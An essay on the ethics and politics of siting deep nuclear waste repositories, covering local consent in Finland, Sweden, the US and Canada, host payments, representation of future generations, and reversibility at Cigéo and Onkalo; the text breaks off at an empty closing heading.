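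In 1983 the Finnish government set a timetable for choosing a nuclear waste burial site by 2000, and geologists screened the whole country before drilling at a few places. By the late 1990s four municipalities remained, two of which, Eurajoki and Loviisa, already had nuclear power stations. Under the Nuclear Energy Act of 1987 the government cannot approve a repository unless the host municipality agrees, and parliament can accept or reject the government's decision but not amend it. Eurajoki's council had opposed permanent disposal until the mid-1990s. In 1999 Posiva, a company the reactor owners had set up, applied to build a repository there, and the council agreed in January 2000. The repository reached the operating-licence stage in 2026.

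In Sweden, the reactor owners' company, SKB, wrote to every municipality in 1992 to ask for volunteers. Two in the far north, Storuman and Malå, agreed to preliminary studies and then held referendums, in which about 71% and 54% voted against going further. SKB left both and concentrated on municipalities that had reactors or were near them. In 2001 and 2002 it asked three councils for permission to drill. Östhammar agreed by 43 votes to 5 and Oskarshamn by 49 to 1, but Tierp refused, and SKB did not drill there.

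SKB chose Forsmark, in Östhammar, in 2009 because its rock has fewer cracks that carry water. In January 2018 a Swedish environmental court advised the government not to approve the repository until SKB answered doubts about whether the copper canisters would corrode. Östhammar cancelled a referendum planned for that March, and its council did not vote until 2020, so the council had much more of the safety evidence than Eurajoki's had in 2000. Swedish law allows the government to override a refusal if the project is vital to the country and no other suitable municipality is likely to accept it, but the government did not need to use this power.

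The United States also planned a broad search. A 1982 law called for comparing several sites in the west and for a second repository, which most people expected to be in the east. By 1986 the Department of Energy had suspended the eastern search and narrowed the western one to Nevada, Texas and Washington State. In December 1987 Congress passed a law, which Nevadans called the "Screw Nevada" law, that ended the comparison and told the department to study only Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The Speaker of the House came from Texas and the House majority leader from Washington State, while Nevada had two of the 435 representatives and no nuclear power station.

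Nevada kept fighting the Yucca Mountain repository after Congress overrode its objection in 2002, and the Obama administration dropped the project in 2010. Staff of the nuclear regulator later concluded that the design met most safety requirements, although the Department of Energy still lacked some of the land and water rights it needed. The main obstacle was therefore political. Taxpayers have paid reactor owners more than $10 billion in damages because the government did not start taking their waste in 1998, as it had promised.

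Canada's government chose deep burial in 2007 and left the search for a site to the Nuclear Waste Management Organization (NWMO), a non-profit that the waste's owners fund. In 2010, the NWMO invited communities to volunteer as hosts. Twenty-two communities had shown interest by 2012, according to the NWMO's *Triennial report 2023-25* (2026), and by 2019 two areas in Ontario remained. Each needed agreement from a municipality and a First Nation, as many of Canada's Indigenous nations are called.

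In the southern area, the municipality of South Bruce voted yes in October 2024 by 1,604 to 1,526. The result would have been reversed if 40 yes voters had voted no. South Bruce's partner, Saugeen Ojibway Nation, had not signed a hosting agreement when the NWMO chose the northern area that November.

Each northern host decided in its own way. Ignace hired consultants and held a vote open to residents aged 16 and over. A volunteer committee then considered the results and advised the council, which agreed in July 2024 to host the repository. Members of Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation questioned regulators, outside experts and opponents of the project, and sent delegations to repositories in Finland and New Mexico. The nation also negotiated its own review. World Nuclear News' *Canada selects location for used nuclear fuel repository* reports that Wabigoon Lake will set conditions based on its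 own values and that the NWMO has agreed to comply with them.

### What four cases can show

The three countries that sought local agreement have a site, and the United States, which overrode an objection, does not. The procedure may not be the reason, because the countries also differ in many other ways. Finns and Swedes tend to trust their public authorities more than Americans do. Finland and Sweden also sit largely on old crystalline rock, so when one community refused, there were plenty of other possible sites. Their municipalities deal directly with the national government, while an American state can use its own courts, water law and senators to resist.

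The United States has also opened a repository, in salt beds near Carlsbad, New Mexico, where it has buried waste from nuclear weapons production since 1999. Many Carlsbad residents wanted the project, but New Mexico never had an absolute veto, so local support may matter more than the exact legal form of consent.

Despite these differences, the cases support two modest conclusions. A country can give a town an absolute veto and still find a site, as Finland did. The Yucca Mountain case also shows that a national majority can win every vote it needs without getting a repository.

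### Who counts as affected

All these procedures require deciding whom to ask, and that choice can reverse the result. Nye County, which contains Yucca Mountain, has supported the repository project there, while the state of Nevada has opposed it. In 1995 the Swiss canton of Nidwalden rejected a repository that residents of the host village, Wolfenschiessen, had supported.

The dispute in Canada is still open. The chosen site is 21 kilometres from Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation and 43 kilometres from Ignace, according to the Impact Assessment Agency of Canada's *Deep Geological Repository (DGR) for Canada's Used Nuclear Fuel Project*. Eagle Lake First Nation, which has about 675 members, argues that it should have been a host too. In December 2024 it asked the Federal Court to cancel the choice of site and order the NWMO either to recognise it as a host or to seek its consent.

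In its *Notice of Application* (2024), Eagle Lake First Nation says the site lies in territory where its members hunt, fish and gather. It also says that Eagle Lake and Wabigoon Lake were one nation when their chief signed a treaty with the Crown in 1873, and that their harvesting areas still overlap. It claims that the NWMO refused it host status because some members had expressed concerns, and did so without giving any criteria. According to The Narwhal, the NWMO maintains that it chose the site after extensive technical study and community engagement, and a director said it still wants to work with Eagle Lake. The court had not set a hearing date by January 2026.

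Eagle Lake argues that its reserve, 79 kilometres from the site, is "only marginally farther" away than the hosts. This argument is weak, because the reserve is almost twice as far away as Ignace and nearly four times as far as Wabigoon Lake. Its argument about territory is stronger. People who consent give up only their own claims, so if two nations hold rights in the same land, one cannot agree for both. But a veto for Eagle Lake would also let it overrule Wabigoon Lake, which has joined the case as a respondent, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Eagle Lake First Nation v. The Attorney General of Canada et al*.

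The allegation about criteria points to a weakness in any search that starts with volunteers. Communities that come forward become the hosts, while neighbours who would have refused may never get a vote. A developer that chooses which communities to recognise can leave out those likely to refuse. The court has not decided whether that happened here, but published criteria would have made the allegation much easier to test.

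The nearby town of Dryden, with several thousand people, provides hospitals, shops and other services to the area. By published distances it is roughly 40 to 60 kilometres from the site, not much farther than Ignace, but it has no hosting agreement. In October 2026 its council asked the federal government not to fast-track the repository, as nuclear-news' *Canada* (2026) reports. The council complained that the NWMO had not adequately dealt with the effects on the town, but it did not oppose the repository itself. The small settlements of Melgund Township are closer to the site than Ignace, but they have no municipal council that could have volunteered.

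Some people think many more communities should have to consent. The Assembly of First Nations, a national organisation, argued in 2024 that the NWMO should obtain consent from every affected First Nation, including those in the same watershed as the site and along transport routes. In Policy Options, the geographer Warren Bernauer and the lawyer Elysia Petrone support this, partly because the NWMO had promised to seek the free, prior and informed consent "of impacted Indigenous peoples".

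Canadian law currently gives Indigenous peoples less protection than that promise does. The government must consult them when a project may harm their rights and, where appropriate, accommodate them, but this duty does not give them a general veto. In 2025 a federal judge relied on the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples to order further consultation with Kebaowek First Nation over a separate site for low-level waste. The Federal Court of Appeal overturned that ruling in October 2026. It held that Canada's 2021 law on the declaration guides future legislation but does not make the declaration's standards part of existing laws.

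Each additional community with a veto makes agreement less likely. If each community has a 90% chance of agreeing and decides independently, the chance that all agree is 81% for two communities and 12% for 20. If every community along the transport route must consent, the waste may well stay where it is, near other communities, including First Nations, that have not agreed to keep it permanently.

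The right to refuse could instead depend on what a community stands to lose. Those who live closest to the site, or who hold rights in the land, would have a veto. A town like Dryden would have an enforceable claim to money for roads, housing and clinics. Communities along the transport route would have a say over routes, escorts and emergency training. The NWMO estimates that the waste will make up under 0.3% of Canada's radioactive shipments, which now number about 2,000 a day, but that share doesn't measure the danger, because used fuel is far more radioactive than most of what travels by road. Eagle Lake would have a veto if it could show that its rights cover the site. An independent body would have to judge such claims before the developer had a preferred site. The NWMO could try this soon, because it is consulting on how to choose a site for a second repository.

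### When a first yes becomes final

Bernauer and Petrone report that Wabigoon Lake stressed it had agreed only to begin the assessment. The planning phase began in January 2026 and the formal impact assessment on 3 July, according to the Impact Assessment Agency of Canada's *Notice of commencement of an impact assessment* (2026). Eagle Lake had asked officials to suspend the process until the court ruled, but the agency replied that only the NWMO could pause the timeline once planning had started. Eagle Lake's lawyer, Kate Kempton, fears that as spending on the project grows, a judge will find it harder to order a new start.

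The federal government may also speed up the project. In June 2026 it began the process of listing the repository as a project of national interest. World Nuclear News' *Canadian repository put forward for federal support* (2026) reports that listing would shift the federal question from "whether" to "how" the project should proceed. The government must consult affected Indigenous peoples before it decides, and Melgund Recreation's *Ottawa Extends Public Consultation on Nuclear Waste Project Designation* (2026) reports that the public can comment until 15 January 2027.

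The hosts agreed to a process that could still end in rejection, and Wabigoon Lake's own review continues. Faster permits need not harm anyone, but if listing the project made federal approval nearly certain before the safety review was finished, it would change what the hosts had agreed to. The government could avoid this by stating in the listing that the project stops if Wabigoon Lake's review rejects it.

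### Does payment buy consent?

Host communities usually receive money. In March 2024, before its residents voted, Ignace signed an agreement worth about C$170 million over several decades. It announced in May 2026 that it had received a lump sum of C$10 million. Members of Wabigoon Lake received individual payments in March 2025 from a "milestone payment" to their government, but the terms of its agreement are not public.

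Critics see these payments as buying consent from people who cannot afford to refuse. The Canadian figures partly support this view. Ignace, which lost its mines decades ago, voted yes by a wide margin. South Bruce narrowly voted yes. It would have received about C$418 million, more than Ignace in total but only about half as much per resident. But two towns are too few to prove much, and South Bruce's closer vote may also be explained by its prosperous farms, which have more to lose if buyers become wary of their produce.

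Other communities have turned money down. The 1987 American law offered Nevada $10 million a year, rising to $20 million once waste arrived, if it gave up its right to object, and Nevada refused. In 2020 members of Saugeen Ojibway Nation voted 1,058 to 170 against a different repository, which would have held waste that was less radioactive, despite a reported offer of C$150 million. The power company had promised not to build without their agreement, and it cancelled the project.

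Offering compensation can even reduce support for a repository. In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee surveyed residents of the Swiss village of Wolfenschiessen. About 51% said they would accept a nuclear waste repository there, but only 25% did when the interviewers added yearly compensation. They concluded that the offer of payment had weakened people's sense of civic duty. Some residents may also have taken a large offer as a sign of danger, although the survey found little evidence of this.

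The best reply to critics of these payments is that a host community serves the whole country and should be compensated for it. A poor town that took the waste without payment would be just as poor and would have the waste as well. This argument justifies paying a community for the burden it takes on but not for its vote, and the timing and conditions of a payment help to show which of the two it is for.

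Sweden offers a good model. In April 2009, two months before SKB chose between Östhammar and Oskarshamn, the industry agreed to make investments worth up to 2 billion kronor in the two municipalities. Three-quarters would go to the one that did not get the repository, so neither had a financial reason to play down problems with its own rock. The money still depended on the project going ahead. Milestone payments carry a different risk, since a community that has come to rely on the next one will find it harder to use its right to withdraw. Developers should therefore publish the terms before the vote, pay for studies however the community votes, and never make a community repay money because it withdrew.

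### Do nuclear towns have a free choice?

Eurajoki, Östhammar and Oskarshamn all had reactors long before they agreed to a repository or to exploratory drilling for one. Many residents work in the nuclear industry, and the municipalities collect taxes from it. Shrader-Frechette's worry about the industry's influence applies here too, because people may hesitate to vote against their main employer.

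Defenders reply that these residents also know more about the risks than most people do, and that the waste is already in their area. Eurajoki would still have had nuclear waste if it had refused the repository. It is also somewhat fair for the places that gained most from nuclear power to take the waste. Ignace and Wabigoon Lake have never had a reactor, so dependence on the industry cannot explain every community's consent. It does not guarantee consent either, since South Bruce, near one of the world's largest nuclear power stations, was almost evenly divided.

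These replies show that a nuclear town can give real consent, but not that it always does. The town has a choice if its reactors and jobs would stay after a refusal, but not if the company lets people believe that the power station depends on a yes. A government can make clear that the town is free to refuse by guaranteeing in writing, before the vote, that a refusal will not affect any reactor's operating licence.

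### Can today's residents agree for later ones?

People who live near the site in 2300 will have had no vote on it. The NWMO expects to start burying waste between 2040 and 2045, when the youngest people who voted in Ignace in 2024 will be in their thirties. The Impact Assessment Agency of Canada expects the whole project, including monitoring after closure, to take about 160 years, so even those voters will probably not live to see most of it.

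Supporters of burial answer that leaving the waste on the surface would also bind later generations, who would have to guard it, repackage it and pay for both. That is a good reason to do something about the waste, but it does not show that Ignace could consent for its descendants. Residents who received a share of the payment have the conflict of interest that Shrader-Frechette identified in proxy consent. Giving the unborn a spokesperson might help, but they still would not have agreed themselves.

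Residents can vote to accept the lorries, the building site and the change in their town's reputation, because they will bear these themselves. No majority or payment, however large, gives them the authority to accept a higher risk of poisoned groundwater for people in later centuries. The regulator should therefore set the long-term safety limit before the vote and apply it equally to willing and unwilling towns. The choice remains open for decades, until workers seal the tunnels, so the people living there at each stage should also have a say in whether to continue.

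## Representing future generations when the decision is made

Some countries have appointed people to speak for future generations. A representative can do this by asking questions, publishing objections or delaying a vote, without having to consent on their behalf. The offices governments have created differ mainly in which of these powers they have.

### Commissioners and parliamentary committees

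| Body | Strongest power | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Wales: Future Generations Commissioner | Reviews public bodies and makes recommendations | In place since 2016 |
| Hungary: parliamentary commissioner, or ombudsman | Investigated complaints and sought to halt environmental damage | Became a deputy ombudsman in 2012 |
| Israel: commission in the Knesset, the parliament | Could delay bills while it prepared an opinion | Lapsed after one term, 2001–2006 |
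| Finland: Committee for the Future | Examines the government's report on the future | Permanent since 2000 |

*The Well-being of Future Generations Act* (Minnis, 2026) describes a 2015 Welsh law that requires public bodies to meet present needs without compromising the ability of future generations to meet their own. The law now covers 55 bodies. Ministers appoint a commissioner for seven years to act as a guardian of future generations' interests. A body that the commissioner reviews must take all reasonable steps to follow the recommendations, unless it has a good reason to refuse or chooses another course.

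Only the first commissioner, Sophie Howe, has used this power, and she did so twice. In a 2026 written answer to the Welsh Parliament (Senedd), the government credited the reviews with changing how public bodies work and helping to bring about a 2023 duty on responsible procurement. Howe also opposed a motorway across wetlands near Newport. The First Minister rejected the motorway in 2019, but he cited its cost as one reason, so it is hard to tell how much her opposition mattered.

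The Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee's *Fit for the Future?* (2026) found that progress under the law had been slow and mixed. Campaigners told the committee that nobody had successfully used the law to challenge a public body's decision. The commissioner's office depends on ministers for money. Reviews cost extra, and new accounting rules stop the commissioner from saving up for them, so the government can limit reviews of its own conduct by not paying for them. The committee wants the Senedd to appoint and fund the commissioner. It also wants the next government to consider letting the commissioner bring legal challenges.

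Stronger offices have not lasted as well. Two researchers, Suzanna Nesom and Eleanor MacKillop, told the committee that the considerable powers of Israel's commission, including the power to delay legislation, led to its end. Members of the Knesset also complained about its cost, so its powers may not have been the only reason. Hungary's parliament elected its first commissioner for future generations in 2008. Four years later, a new constitution put several ombudsmen under a single chief. The deputy for future generations must now persuade that chief before a case can go to the Constitutional Court. Unborn people cannot vote against a parliament that weakens their office, as pensioners could if it weakened one for them.

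Finland avoids this problem by giving the work to a committee of 17 members of parliament. Other members are less likely to see the committee as a rival, and voters can remove anyone on it. But it does not normally handle bills and cannot stop them, and its members have to please today's voters. It can help a parliament that has overlooked the long term, but it is less useful when present and future people want different things. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Senedd for Future Generations* (2026) also proposes doing more of this work inside parliament, and points out that Scotland is replacing its separate Futures Forum with a service within the Scottish Parliament.

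### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly brings together randomly chosen residents, who hear from experts, discuss a question and make recommendations. Its members do not have to seek re-election. *Climate crisis, intergenerational domination and representation of future generations* (Ojanen, 2019) argues that this kind of public deliberation is the best way to represent people whose values nobody knows. Participants have to explain their views to each other, which encourages them to consider how a decision would look to future generations. People alive today also keep their democratic rights.

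In 2016 South Australia asked a citizens' jury of about 350 people whether the state should store nuclear waste from other countries. Two-thirds opposed it under any circumstances. The jury was advisory, and the premier still proposed a referendum, but he dropped the plan in 2017 after the opposition party withdrew its support. Many jurors objected that the economic case was weak and that Aboriginal people had not consented. These are good reasons, but they mainly concern people alive now, and an assembly may not speak for future generations unless it is given that task.

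### The future design experiments

In future design, a method that Japanese researchers developed in the early 2010s, some or all of the participants represent future generations. They imagine living decades from now, at their present age, and argue for what people would want then. Saijo (2025), who founded the method, reviews the evidence for it in *Future design*.

In the first experiment, in 2014, 180 Japanese students formed 60 groups of three. The groups played in sequences of five, with each group representing a generation. Each group had up to ten minutes to choose between two options and divide the money. The first group could take 3,600 yen (option A) or 2,700 yen (option B). Choosing A reduced both amounts by 900 yen for the next group, while choosing B left them unchanged. If the first three groups all chose A, the fourth had to choose between 900 yen and nothing.

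In 35 of the groups, one member was told to negotiate on behalf of later groups, although this person was still paid from the group's money. Of these groups, 60% chose the sustainable option, B, compared with 28% of the 25 groups without a representative. The representatives also seem to have persuaded others, since 54% of the other members of their groups favoured B by the end, compared with 28% of people in groups without a representative. However, the 60 results were not fully independent, because there were only 12 sequences and each group could see what earlier ones had chosen.

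When researchers repeated the experiment in Dhaka, Bangladesh, about 30% of groups chose B with or without a representative. They then asked every participant to imagine being in the next generation, say what they would want the current one to choose, and then decide as themselves. This raised the share choosing B to over 80%. Saijo reports that two better-known ideas have not worked in the laboratory: giving parents extra votes for their children, and Rawls's device of having people choose without knowing their own position.

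Kuo, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the method in *The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax*, a survey of 950 people in Taiwan. They asked half of the respondents to imagine being part of a future generation. This raised the probability of choosing a carbon tax over a scheme without one by 11%, but nobody had to pay the tax. They also cite a study in which a similar exercise did not make people more willing to donate to environmental groups.

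The Japanese town of Yahaba has used future design since 2015. Residents who had taken part later proposed higher water charges, which the town adopted. This is encouraging because they chose to pay more themselves, but they might have done the same after an ordinary discussion of the water supply.

*Future generations and intergenerational sustainability towards SDGs* (Ghinna and Kotani, 2025) reviewed 119 publications and found few that followed changes in behaviour over the long run. Saijo was an author of 23 of the 119 and Kotani of 18, so the field needs more tests by people who did not help to develop its methods. The game also leaves out the hardest part of the problem, which is that people often disagree about what would be best for later generations. Everyone in the game knew that later groups would want more money.

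### How a German court protected future freedom

A court can order a government to change a law, which none of these bodies can do. In Neubauer, young people and others challenged Germany's Federal Climate Change Act of 2019. The Act required emissions to be at least 55% below their 1990 level by 2030 and set yearly limits until then. For the years after 2030, it only required the government to set further limits in 2025.

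In *Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially successful* (2021), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court explains that the state's constitutional duty to protect the natural foundations of life includes a duty to reach climate neutrality. Parliament had set the goal of keeping warming well below 2°C and preferably to 1.5°C. Because carbon dioxide mostly stays in the atmosphere, Germany can emit only a limited amount more if it is to meet this goal. Whatever it emits before 2030 reduces what it can emit later, and as the remainder shrinks, the constitution will require harsher restrictions. Almost everything people do still causes some emissions, so these restrictions could affect nearly every kind of freedom.

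Suppose a country can emit 70 more units. If it emits 6 a year for ten years, it has 10 left and must then cut its emissions steadily to zero in just over three years. If it emits 4 a year, it has 30 left and can take 15 years to reach zero. The shorter period is much harder on people because they have less time to develop alternatives to fossil fuels.

The court therefore held that the Act already threatened the complainants' future freedom, and that one generation may not use up most of the allowance and leave the next with drastic cuts. It gave parliament until the end of 2022 to specify how emissions should fall after 2030. But it did not overturn the 55% target, and it found no breach of the state's duty to protect people from climate change itself. Parliament responded in 2021 with a stricter target of 65% by 2030 and climate neutrality by 2045. In 2024 it loosened the Act by removing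 the binding yearly limits for individual sectors of the economy.

The Federal Constitutional Court stated in its full order that people not yet born currently have no fundamental rights. The state has a duty to protect them, but nobody can sue on their behalf. The complainants succeeded because they could expect to live under the later restrictions themselves. A teenager could make this argument about the 2050s, but nobody alive could make it about a waste repository that might leak in 10,000 years. The argument also works only if a present choice will force the state to restrict people later, which is easier to show for a limited carbon allowance than for an edited gene.

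### Do the UN declaration and the climate opinion bind anyone?

United Nations members adopted the Declaration on Future Generations in September 2024. It contains principles and political commitments but is not legally binding. It defines future generations as those that do not yet exist, which is useful because governments often consult young people instead. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why future generations need a seat at the table* criticises the European Commission's 2026 strategy on fairness between generations for focusing largely on the young. According to the Centre, the declaration acknowledges a proposal for a UN special envoy for future generations, but this does not create the post.

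In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, gave an advisory opinion on states' climate obligations. The opinion is not legally binding (*Climate justice*, 2025), but the treaties and general rules of international law it interprets are. The court held that fairness between generations, or intergenerational equity, should guide how the climate treaties are interpreted but is not a separate obligation under them. A government therefore does not breach the treaties just by being unfair to later generations, but a court can consider those generations' interests when deciding whether the government's climate plan is ambitious enough.

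Lalonde (2026), in *Implications of the ICJ's Advisory Opinion on State Obligations around Climate Change*, welcomes the court's finding that states which break their climate obligations may owe reparations. He objects that the court usually mentioned present and future generations together and did not recognise future generations as having rights of their own. Lalonde helped prepare a petition to the court, so he was not a neutral observer, but the court's cautious treatment of intergenerational equity supports his criticism. Neither the opinion nor Lalonde's paper provides for a representative who can bring a case on behalf of the unborn.

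### Who holds the representative to account?

Voters can remove a member of parliament who ignores them, but unborn people cannot appoint a representative, give instructions or complain that someone has misrepresented them. A commissioner could present personal political views as the wishes of future generations, and nobody could prove otherwise. On solar geoengineering, for example, the Centre for Future Generations argues that failing to do research could leave later people without knowledge they need. An opponent could just as sincerely claim to speak for the same people, on the grounds that they might have to keep aerosol flights going for a century.

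Giving representatives of future generations real power could also weaken living voters. If births continued at about 130 million a year, 26 billion people would be born over the next 200 years, compared with just over 8 billion alive today. If everyone counted equally, officials speaking for the unborn would hold about three-quarters of the votes. Even a single commissioner with a veto could block a law that most people wanted. Poor people might also have to give up help they need now for benefits that may never arrive.

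### Can representatives question without deciding?

One reply is that representatives should be able to delay a decision, question it and demand reasons, but not make it. Demanding reasons takes no power away from voters and gives them more information. Some evidence suggests it also changes decisions. In a field experiment in Nepal that used the same kind of game as the Japanese studies, 64% chose the sustainable option, and 85% did when the researchers published people's reasons and kept them for later groups.

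Outside an experiment, officials can answer a question without changing what they do. Welsh public bodies must respond to the commissioner's recommendations, yet the Senedd's *Landmark Future Generations Act failing to deliver the change it promised* (2026) reports that they still fail to put long-term thinking ahead of short-term budget pressures. A duty to give reasons is likely to work better if, before the decision, a named minister must publicly answer specific questions, such as how later people could reverse it and who would pay.

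A power to delay bills can amount to a power to block them, because a delay of three months can kill a bill when an election is close. The philosopher Kristian Ekeli has proposed letting a third of the members of parliament postpone until after the next election a law that could seriously harm later generations. Voters could still remove the people who hold this power, but a minority could use it to obstruct laws it dislikes for other reasons.

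The power of a commissioner for future generations to delay decisions should apply only to choices that later parliaments could not easily undo. The commissioner could use it once for each proposal, for a fixed period, and parliament could end the delay early by a public vote with written reasons, so elected representatives would keep the final say. A commissioner would have to persuade others, but might still promote personal views. Parliament could reduce this risk by appointing several commissioners who disagree with each other and limiting them to basic interests, such as safe water, that later people will almost certainly share. A single fixed term and a guaranteed budget would make it harder for a government to punish commissioners for criticism.

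These limits mean that a determined majority could still impose serious harm on later generations, unless a court stopped it. A power to delay is also useless when the harm comes from doing nothing, as when a government leaves nuclear waste in surface stores or puts off cutting emissions. In those cases the representative needs the power to demand a plan by a fixed date. The German court did this in Neubauer and left the plan's contents to parliament.

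## Keeping a repository reversible and deciding when to close it

Filling a deep geological repository takes decades, and people can still change their minds about it until workers seal the last tunnel. The Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), an OECD body through which governments cooperate on nuclear matters, spent four years studying how. Its report *Reversibility and Retrievability (R&R) for the Deep Disposal of High-Level Radioactive Waste* (2011) distinguishes reversibility, the ability to reconsider decisions as the project goes along, from retrievability, the technical ability to take the waste back out. A country can have retrievability without reversibility if its canisters are within reach but no law requires anyone to reconsider earlier decisions.

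### The retrievability scale

The NEA's scale follows a package of waste through six stages. A "cell" is the chamber or borehole that holds it underground.

| Stage | Where the package is | How people could get it back | Care it still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | In an interim store | Lift it out, as the store's design allows | Constant management and guarding |
| 2 | In an open cell underground | Run the placing machinery in reverse | Management of the cell and the whole site |
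| 3 | In a sealed cell | Prepare the site underground and break the seal | Upkeep of the access tunnels |
| 4 | Behind filled-in tunnels | Dig the tunnels out again | Guards, records and inspections, but no upkeep below |
| 5 | In a closed repository | Sink new shafts and build new surface plant | Records and some monitoring from the surface |
| 6 | In the distant future, in a decaying container | Mine the waste like ore | None, though site markers may help |

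Retrieval becomes more expensive at each stage because workers have to undo everything done since the package arrived. The need for care also falls, because the added layers of clay, concrete and rock provide protection that previously depended on guards and engineers. Keeping the waste easy to retrieve therefore means relying more on later people to look after it.

The scale does not include costs, but the NEA expects that retrieving the waste would cost about as much as burying it did, or more. Whoever retrieved it would need a new licence, facilities for handling damaged containers and somewhere else to put the waste.

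The type of rock also affects how easily waste can be retrieved. Tunnels in hard crystalline rock mostly stand without support, while tunnels in clay may need bolts and linings. Salt creeps and closes around the containers, especially hot ones, so they can become hard to reach long before anyone decides to close the repository.

None of the national programmes that the NEA surveyed relies on retrieval to make a closed repository safe. The regulator must be satisfied that the repository would be safe even if nobody ever retrieved the waste. Without this rule, a government could license a doubtful site by promising that someone else would fix it later.

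### France's hundred years

France has gone furthest in writing reversibility into law. A 1991 law ordered research into deep disposal and two alternatives. Académie des technologies (2026) lists these as long-term storage and the separation and transmutation of long-lived waste, which converts it into shorter-lived material. In 2006 parliament chose deep disposal and required it to be reversible for at least 100 years. A 2016 law set out how the government could authorise the repository, called Cigéo (nuclear-news, *Cigéo*, 2026).

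Andra, the national waste agency, wants to build the Cigéo repository near Bure in eastern France. It would hold about 83,000 cubic metres of the most dangerous waste in a layer of clay some 500 metres down. The first waste would arrive in 2050, and filling it would take around a century. Yaktu's *Cigéo reçoit un avis favorable, mais pas encore l'autorisation de création* (2026) reports an official cost estimate of €33.36 billion, up from €25 billion in 2016.

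The law divides the decision into steps. Andra applied for authorisation in January 2023, and in November 2025 the nuclear safety authority, ASNR, judged its safety case satisfactory for this stage. If the government issues a decree, a pilot phase begins, in which Andra must test the equipment under real conditions and confirm that the repository is reversible. Andra then reports the results, and ASNR, a national scientific board and parliament's science office each assess them. ASNR explains that the government must then put a bill to parliament that sets the terms for full operation and adapts the conditions of reversibility. The 2016 law also requires a review of reversibility at least every five years, and only a further act of parliament can authorise final closure.

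A parliament voting after the pilot phase will know far more than the one that voted in 2006. But by then the repository will be partly built, billions of euros will have been spent, and there will be no other place for the waste. Parliament could still refuse, but that will be much harder than it would be today.

A public inquiry on the application closed on 16 July 2026 after receiving 3,166 contributions. In August the inquiry commission gave a favourable opinion with two reservations, about parliamentary oversight and reversibility, according to nuclear-news' *Cigéo Nuclear Waste Project Receives Favorable Opinion With Two Reservations* (2026). Yaktu adds that the commission wanted parliament to have more control over the pilot phase and the reversibility reviews. The commission also recommended deciding, before the government signs the decree, how nearby municipalities will tax the site.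 The opinion does not authorise construction, and the government does not have to follow it.

The reservations address a gap in the law, which leaves largely open whether a five-yearly review is a serious chance to stop or a meeting at which Andra presents its progress. In 2025 Andra asked the national association of local information committees what the reviews could contribute (Anccli, 2026). If the developer shapes the reviews of its own project, they may never address whether the project should continue. A report by parliament's science office, published by the Sénat in June 2026, also discussed whether the inquiry had come too early.

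Critics think the promise of reversibility has weakened. The French group Global Chance (2024) recalls that when officials first favoured deep disposal in the early 1980s, reversibility meant that later generations could easily recover the waste. ASNR now defines it as the ability of successive generations to continue or reassess earlier choices. This includes retrieving waste packages, but only on terms and over a period that fit the strategy for closing the repository. The closure plan therefore limits retrieval, which reverses the earlier priority. The hundred-year minimum for reversibility may also add little, since Cigéo would take about that long to fill.

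### Finland's licence

Finland has relied less on reversibility, and its law has no counterpart to France's hundred-year reversibility requirement. Its parliament approved the Onkalo repository after the host municipality agreed. On 22 October 2026 the government granted Posiva, the reactor owners' company, the world's first operating licence for a spent nuclear fuel repository.

The licence lets Posiva dispose of up to 6,500 tonnes of uranium in spent fuel, or about 3,300 canisters, according to World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026). It also covers small amounts of other radioactive waste. Machines will lower each copper-and-iron canister into a hole in the rock about 430 metres down and surround it with bentonite, a clay that swells when wet. Workers will then fill the tunnel with more clay and seal it. A canister will therefore move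 from stage 2 to stage 4 while others are still at the surface.

Posiva had not begun disposal by the end of November 2026. Joule Post's *Finland Licensed the World's First Deep Geological Repository in October 2026* (2026) gives the first half of 2027 as the expected start, but Posiva has given no detailed schedule. Workers started drilling the first hole for a real canister in August (World Nuclear News' *Drilling of deposition holes starts at Onkalo*, 2026). Tests still have to be done at the plant that seals the canisters and especially in the tunnels (World Nuclear News' *Finnish regulator gives positive decision on used fuel repository*, 2026). The regulator, STUK, must then inspect the facility before Posiva may open it.

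Posiva has to give STUK a new safety assessment and an updated case for long-term safety within ten years of the licence. These can use evidence from the first years of operation that no test could provide. The company expects to keep burying fuel until the 2120s and then fill and close the repository.

The operator of Finland's repository applied for a licence only to the end of 2070, according to Xinhua's *Finnish regulator backs operating license for world's 1st spent nuclear fuel repository* (2026). At the planned maximum of 60 canisters a year, it could bury about 2,600 by then, so it would need another licence to finish. That gives a later government a natural point to reconsider. But most of the fuel would already lie behind clay and seals, and nothing requires Finland's parliament to debate the matter, whereas French law requires a parliamentary debate.

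### Finish the job or leave the choice open?

One side of the dispute holds that the people who used the electricity should fully deal with the waste, so that later generations do not have to guard it. A sealed repository also keeps working through wars and bankruptcies, whereas an open one needs pumps, ventilation, and guards to stop anyone from taking the plutonium in spent fuel for weapons. The NEA also warns that work on making retrieval easier may persuade people that retrieval will be necessary.

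The other side argues that later people should be free to choose, because they may find a fault in the design, invent a better treatment or want the uranium and plutonium as fuel. The *Rapport de la Commission d'enquête sur la sureté et la sécurité*, from a 2018 National Assembly inquiry, records that Pierre-Franck Chevet, then France's chief nuclear regulator, considered reversibility indispensable because a new technology might appear within a century. The inquiry also often heard doubts that the project would be reversible in practice.

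Each side overstates what it can deliver. The Finns who approved Onkalo in 2001 will not finish the job, because people not yet born will close it in the 2120s. Today's Finns can supply only a workable design, enough money and a plan. Defenders of free choice cannot give later generations the choice without also giving them work, because a generation that inherits an open repository must maintain it whether or not it wanted to decide anything.

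In the late 1980s, Sweden's advisory council on nuclear waste proposed, as a compromise, that a repository should make inspection and repair unnecessary but not impossible. Later generations could then safely ignore the waste or take charge of it. A 1983 Swedish study had reached a similar position. It assumed that future generations would be responsible for their own conscious actions and that the present one owed them good information about what was buried.

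The council's formula puts containment ahead of retrieval, so engineers should leave out any feature that eases retrieval if it would let water reach the canisters sooner. Onkalo roughly fits the formula, since the clay and copper need no attention and the canisters will probably be intact for a very long time. But "not impossible" is a low standard, because retrieval could cost tens of billions of euros and still meet it.

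### Keeping the waste in monitored storage

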